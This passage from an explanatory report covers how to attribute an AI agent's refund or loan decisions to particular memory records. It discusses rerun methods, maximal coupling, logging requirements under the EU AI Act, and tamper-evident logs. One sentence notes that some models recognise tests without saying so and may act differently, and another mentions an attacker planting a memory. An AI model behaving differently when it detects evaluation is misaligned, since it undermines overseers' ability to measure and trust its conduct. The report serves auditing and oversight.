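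When reruns are used to make a statistical estimate, tool failures can occur at different moments than in the original run, as long as they are equally frequent and occur independently. But if an investigator restores 50 copies with the same seed for tool failures, the failures follow the same sequence in all 50. She then has 50 samples of the model's choices but only one of the tools' behaviour, so her confidence interval will be too narrow.

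Whichever method she uses, she should start with unchanged reruns. For exact replay, she counts how many actions match the original. If five in 100 differ without any edit, a difference of four in 100 after removing M-087 is no evidence of an effect. Mahale would bar investigators from reporting any effect smaller than this background rate. For repeated sampling, she can't infer Tuesday's refund rate from the one original refund. She can decide how large a gap she will accept, then compare the refund rate in the unchanged reruns with the rate in logged conversations about similar parcels.

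She also needs to start the runs with and without M-087 from the same restored state. The difference between them is then a real effect of the record in that state. Whether the record had the same effect on Tuesday depends on how closely the restored state matches Tuesday's.

### Using the same random draws with different prompts

Removing M-087 changes the probabilities of the agent's next move, so even the same random draw can lead to a different choice. With invented numbers, suppose the agent can send a link, ask a question or issue a refund. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and finds the range it falls in:

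| Option | Range with M-087 | Range without M-087 |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Question | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Refund | 0.2 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

The same draw selects the same option in both cases only if it is below 0.1 or above 0.7, which happens 40% of the time. The question has a probability of 0.1 in both cases, but no draw selects it in both, because changing the link's range also shifted the question's range.

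Mahale recommends a known method called maximal coupling, which makes the two choices agree as often as their probabilities allow. Let $p$ be the original probabilities and $q$ the new ones. The software keeps the original option $x$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right),$$

and otherwise draws from the options that have become more likely. If the original choice was a refund, it stays a refund with probability $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$ and otherwise becomes a link. Links and questions stay as they were. Across many runs, the three options still appear with their new probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

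The two choices now agree 50% of the time. In general, they agree with probability $1 - TV$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one set into the other:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|.$$

The advantage of maximal coupling can be much greater when the vocabulary is large. In Mahale's tests at a distance of 0.18, runs matched 82% of the time with maximal coupling. When they reused the same draw, they matched 41% of the time in one test with 32 tokens, and as little as 0.4% of the time with 100,000 tokens, which is closer to a real model's vocabulary.

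The method needs an extra pass through the model at each step because the software needs both sets of probabilities. Each random draw must also depend only on the run, the step and the repeat number. If the draws came from a single running list, a version that used an extra number would have all its later draws misaligned, as with the restored snapshots.

Mahale tested this on made-up probabilities, not on a language model. Long replies will still diverge from the original. Even if the distance were only 0.02 at every token, the chance that 50 tokens in a row agree would be $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$.

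Coupling also doesn't settle whether this customer's refund needed M-087. In the example, 62.5% of the refunds disappear without the record, which is the bottom of the 62.5% to 87.5% range calculated earlier from the same refund rates. Coupling gives the lowest figure because it assumes as much agreement as possible, and it adds no new evidence about the case. If the shop ran its own model and had saved the original draws, it could reuse them to see what its software would have produced. But that result could depend on the order in which the software lists its tokens, which has nothing to do with the memory.

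### Comparing runs before and after a summary

Researchers can return an agent to a fixed point in a run and sample several continuations from there. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* to measure the effect of context compression. When an agent's history grows too long for the prompt, software replaces much of it with a summary. They took 590 points in AppWorld runs where a summary had replaced recent history and rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded steps. They then let the agent continue several times with the full recent history and several times with the summary, producing 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each.

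The agent's first action after a summary was blocked or failed about 11 more times per 100 continuations than with the full history. The agent also repeated earlier calls more often, and this effect grew at the second action. It could still look up the information again in the apps, but that took extra work.

Min and colleagues checked that both versions repeated the same recorded steps, but not that the steps led to the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that identical steps can have different results, as the random tool failures showed. The states probably did match in Min and colleagues' study, because it used no random failures and AppWorld behaved consistently in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's small checks. Occasional mismatches would also tend to obscure a difference between the two versions rather than create one, unless they happened more often in one version.

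*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, followed runs to the end. It used nine continuations of each kind at 197 points and switched off later summaries, so that each comparison measured the effect of only one summary. In runs that had originally failed, 20 summaries lowered the success rate, four raised it and 43 made no difference. Chance alone would raise the rate about as often as lower it, so at least some of the harm was real. Another 27 summaries lowered the rate in runs that had originally succeeded, so a search limited to failed runs would have missed them. Only 11 of the 197 summaries did severe harm, cutting the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, for example from nine successes in nine to four in nine.

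The shop could use this design to test the merge that produced M-140. The engineer would run the agent repeatedly from the same point, giving it the two original lessons in some runs and the merged sentence in the others, and compare the refund rates. The difference would measure the effect of losing the condition about lost parcels.

### Tools that cannot run twice

The engineer can't issue a hundred real refunds or send a customer a hundred test emails to find out how often her agent takes those actions. Shah excludes tools with real side effects. Mahale suggests labelling every tool in advance as free of side effects, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe. Replay software should refuse to run an unsafe tool and record the refusal, so that a reader knows which runs stopped early.

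If she only wants to know whether the agent decides to pay, she can stop each run when it writes the refund command. She then needs no simulated payment system, because nothing after the command affects the count. In another part of their first study, Min and colleagues sampled 24 possible next actions from each version of a prompt without carrying any of them out. After correction for sampling noise, the distribution of actions differed from the one under the full history by a total variation distance of 0.149 when the agent had the latest steps word for word, 0.233 when it had a summary of them and 0.289 when it had neither.

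This works only up to the first unsafe action. To see what the agent does next, the engineer has to supply a result. She can use the recorded result if the agent makes the same call as on Tuesday. But without M-087, the agent may open the courier's page instead of the payment record, and if it didn't open that page on Tuesday, there is no recording. She could use an archived copy of the page if the courier has one. Otherwise she has to write a plausible page, and the agent's next decision will depend partly on what she wrote.

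Simulated tools also tend to be more reliable than real ones. A real payment system might time out after sending the money, and the agent might then pay twice. A simulation that always responds promptly would not reveal this. A simulated customer may be more patient than a real one, or may accept a tracking link that a real one would reject. Some models also recognise tests without mentioning it, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found, so an obviously artificial shop could change the behaviour she is trying to measure.

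She can check for such problems by running ordinary cases through the simulation with every memory in place. If the agent refunds 80% of late parcels in the live logs but only 50% of similar ones in the simulation, the simulation is affecting its decisions. A close match is evidence that the simulation is accurate for runs like those in the logs, but it is weaker evidence for runs without M-087, which may call tools in ways the live agent seldom did.

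## What records would let an outsider check the answer, and does the law require them?

The shop's engineer is investigating her own company's system, so if the log is unclear, she can look up an old version of M-087 or ask a colleague which model was running on Tuesday. An outsider, such as an auditor, a regulator or the customer's lawyer, has only the saved records that the shop agrees or is legally required to hand over.

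Mahale's specification for such records has four levels. Level 0 is what EU law requires, which is a general description of the system plus logs in as much detail as its provider chooses. With a level 1 record, an outsider can reconstruct the steps behind one decision. With level 2, she can change a step and rerun it, while later steps reuse their original random draws. Level 3 adds what someone would need to contest the resulting attribution.

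### Twelve things to record

Levels 1 to 3 have twelve requirements between them. Here they are for the late-parcel refund, with invented details and Mahale's view of the costs:

| Level | What to record | In the refund case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order of the steps, and whose output each one used | The memory search fed the model call | Low |
| 1 | Type of each step | Memory read, model call, payment | Low |
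| 1 | Every input and output | The exact prompt, with version 3 of M-087 | Grows with traffic |
| 1 | A fixed rule for the outcome, with no model involved | "The payment system accepted a refund" | Low |
| 2 | A key for each random draw | Run 5512, step 2, repeat 0 | Nothing at the design stage, impossible later |
| 2 | The model's token probabilities | How likely "refund" was, compared with "link" | Highest |
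| 2 | Versions of the model, software and hardware | The model that ran on Tuesday | Low |
| 2 | Whether each tool is safe to run again | Tracking page: yes. Payment: no | Low |
| 2 | Outside data that the tools read, and when | The payment record at 14:04 | Grows with traffic |
| 3 | Logs for as long as the system's documentation | Ten years | A policy choice |
| 3 | Who holds which part | Shop: prompts. Model company: random draws | Needs several companies |
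| 3 | Effects with their signs, and how many shares were undefined | M-087: −0.10 direct, −0.40 through later steps | Low |

The random key is the most urgent item, because nobody can recreate the draws afterwards if the software saved nothing about them.

Mahale says that "which component caused this" becomes answerable only at level 2. That is true for questions about a single run with its original random draws, but anyone with the exact prompt and access to the same model can estimate M-087's effect by sampling repeatedly with and without it.

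The token probabilities take up the most storage. Suppose one run makes 20 model calls, each with a prompt of 30,000 tokens and a reply of 100. At about four bytes per token, the prompts take up 2.4 megabytes. The replies contain 2,000 tokens, and before each one the model assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities take up 400 megabytes, about 170 times as much as the prompts. Mahale expects companies to negotiate this requirement away. Without the probabilities, investigators can still attribute effects, but their estimates of what travelled through later steps become less precise. A team that still has the model could also recompute the probabilities from the saved prompts.

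A company that uses a hosted model can't reach level 2 alone, because the model's provider controls the random draws and the servers. A tracing tool that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults leaves out the prompts and search results that level 1 requires, so Mahale may be too optimistic in writing that most tracing tools already deliver level 1.

The specification covers agents in general and has two gaps for memory. The records it specifies include the data that a tool read, but not the rest of the memory store. An investigator needs a copy of Tuesday's store, or a version history to rebuild it from, to find out that deleting M-087 would have brought M-305 into the prompt. The specification also ties each decision to a single run and doesn't explicitly provide for links between runs. M-140 was created in March by merging lessons from earlier cases, so the investigator would need provenance records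 as well.

No provider has tried to follow the specification. Mahale reasoned about the costs but did not measure them. Nobody knows how often two investigators working from the same complete record would reach the same answer.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies many of its duties only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including systems that assess creditworthiness. It doesn't list refunding parcels, so the shop probably has none of the duties described here. Suppose instead that a lender uses a similar agent, and the agent turns down an applicant after recalling a record of earlier defaults in her street.

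The Act separates the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. Four articles matter most for the applicant:

| Article | Duty | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | The provider must report and investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
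| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

All four articles were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 12 and 19, on the ground that standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, but kept the original date for Articles 73 and 86. Mahale points out that for 16 months people have a right to an explanation, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs that could support one.

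That right may also cover fewer people than it seems to. The same regulation amended Article 111, which covers high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start. The Act applies to operators of those systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. Deployers count as operators, so a lender whose agent is already running by then could argue that Article 86 doesn't bind it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

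### Logs without required contents

Even from December 2027, the lender's logs may not show which memories its agent recalled. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must help to identify risks and major modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to let deployers monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, and not for credit agents. Logs for biometric systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

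The provider must also describe how the system's components fit together. Mahale notes that this produces a general diagram, made before the system goes on sale, which doesn't record what happened when the agent assessed this applicant. The provider must keep the description for ten years, but the logs for at least six months. According to the legal text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, a provider that is a financial institution keeps its logs under financial services law instead. Mahale doubts that those rules require enough detail to trace causes.

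Article 21, which the EU also postponed to December 2027, lets an authority with a good reason demand the logs, but the provider will have decided what they contain.

### What an explanation has to cover

Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The lender doesn't have to say which component of the system produced the output. It could reply that the agent recommended refusal, a member of staff agreed, and the main reason was the applicant's low income relative to the loan.

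The applicant might argue that if the record about her street decided the case, it was a main element and the lender should have mentioned it. But the lender would first have to know that the record decided the case, and the Act doesn't require the tests that could show this. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that left out the record would fail that standard, and the applicant would have no way to know it was missing.

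### Investigating a serious incident

Article 73 comes closest to requiring providers to find causes. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. It must then investigate. The causal link only has to be to the system as a whole, so a provider can report the incident without knowing which memory was involved.

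The European Commission's *Article 73* page also states that a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Deleting a suspect record from an agent's live memory store could be such an alteration, so an engineer should first copy the whole store and run removal tests on the copy.

### The European logging standard

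The Act leaves technical detail to standards, but Mahale found that the European Commission's request for a logging standard doesn't list what logs must contain. The request requires the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12, which sets no minimum log contents for a credit agent.

The resulting draft is prEN 18229-1. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, opened it for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a Luxembourg overview, still lists it as under development. The draft is on sale, and the web page for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows its opening pages, although Mahale writes that drafts at this stage are not public.

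In the draft, traceability under Article 12 means that someone can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and kept to its intended purpose. The lender's agent could pass this conformity test even if nobody could tell which record led to the refusal. Its software could also match the approved version exactly even if its memory store had changed every day since approval.

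Other parts of the draft would help an investigator more. It mentions analysing chains of causes as one use for logged events. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, providers would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

Comments on the draft may not be addressed until the next version, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that certain AI standards can skip the final vote if the response to the draft is positive. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a published standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirements only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

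### The case against keeping everything

Saving every prompt, memory and tool result for ten years is the simplest way to avoid missing evidence, but these records are full of personal data. M-087 describes two other customers, so if the shop gave the late-parcel customer the complete prompt, it would reveal their cases to her. The lender's record of defaults in one street could reveal information about the applicant's neighbours. A full archive would also keep every customer's messages in one place, so a single break-in could expose them all.

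Long retention can also conflict with data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organisations may keep personal data and lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances. It has exceptions, such as for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The AI Act generally leaves the GDPR unaffected, and Article 19 lets data protection law override the six-month minimum. A lender that kept logs for ten years because of Mahale's specification couldn't rely on the AI Act's ten-year duty, which covers the documentation and not the logs. Mahale acknowledges this conflict but doesn't analyse it.

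Storage costs depend on what the company saves. With the figures used earlier, 100,000 runs a month produce 240 gigabytes of prompts. Six months of prompts take up about 1.4 terabytes and ten years about 29 terabytes, which many companies could afford to store. Saving all the token probabilities as well would bring the ten-year total to about 4,800 terabytes.

A company could keep complete records for a limited time and keep disputed ones longer. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, describes a similar approach in a companion draft, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, under which companies store long term only the logs they need for regulatory or legal purposes. But some causes are discovered late. If someone learns in December that an attacker planted a memory in January, the records of most affected runs may be gone.

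Destroying a memory's encryption key, as in the design by Ameur and colleagues, makes the memory easier to erase. This gives the customer whose data it held more privacy, but nobody can then rerun a decision that used the memory, which makes the decision harder to contest.

### Showing that nobody has altered the log

An outsider also has to consider that the shop might have edited its records before handing them over. One defence is to chain the entries together. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. If $e_t$ is entry number $t$, its fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

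$$h_t = H(e_t, h_{t-1}).$$

If the shop later removes M-087 from the prompt in entry 40, $h_{40}$ and every fingerprint after it will change. The shop could recompute them all, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with someone it doesn't control. An auditor can then recompute the chain and compare it with the deposited fingerprints.

The shop can delete the text of an entry and keep its fingerprint, so erasure doesn't break the chain. But the fingerprint of a very short text can reveal the text. If an entry contained only a four-digit door code, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 10,000 codes and find the match. The shop can prevent this by mixing a long random number into each entry before computing its fingerprint, then deleting the number along with the text.

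A chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the deposit. It doesn't show that the entry was accurate when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every step. For that, an auditor needs some assurance about the software, for example from a device that confirms which program was running.

Such protections seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering or carry such a guarantee. They also found no set of tests that covers the whole chain of provenance, and few systems that use detailed provenance for several purposes, such as debugging, safety and audits. They searched by following citations from 15 chosen works, so they caution that a system missing from their tables may still exist. MemLineage, which signs memories and keeps an append-only log, shows that some of this protection is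 feasible, but it covers the history of memories and not the full record of each decision.

### What access an outside evaluator would need

Even with an authentic log, an evaluator has to run the agent to test influence, and different tests need different access:

| What she wants to check | What she needs |
|---|---|
| Whether M-087 was in the prompt | The saved prompt and a fingerprint deposited at the time |
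| Whether M-087 made the refund more likely | Permission to send edited prompts to the same model version, often hundreds of times |
| What would happen if the shop deleted M-087 | A copy of Tuesday's memory store and search software |
| What the agent would do after a different choice | Recorded or simulated tools |
| Whether this run would have changed with the same random draws | The random keys and control over the servers that run the model |

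She should also choose the cases and the edits herself. If the shop ran the tests and sent her the results, it could leave out memories it didn't want her to examine. To protect customers, she could work inside the company's systems without taking copies away. Under the draft that VDE describes, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission, can store them securely and will delete them when they no longer need them.

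The AI Act gives one authority, the EU's AI Office, powers that come close to this. Under Article 75a, which the 2026 regulation added, the Office can order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it, and retain data. The Office can also appoint independent experts and auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. They don't extend to a lender or shop that builds an agent on another company's model. The article doesn't specify whether "access" includes rerunning decisions with edited memories. Article 86 gives the loan applicant a right to an explanation, but no right to send in an evaluator.

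Even with full access, an evaluator can only rerun a model that still exists. Mahale's specification calls for a record of the model's version, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the model available. A lender can store a copy of an open model, but it depends on the provider to keep a hosted one available. If the provider retires the model after two years, an evaluator in the fifth year can read the prompt that contained the record about the applicant's street, but she can't test what the model would have decided without that record. Testing a newer model wouldn't settle this, because it might respond differently to the same record.
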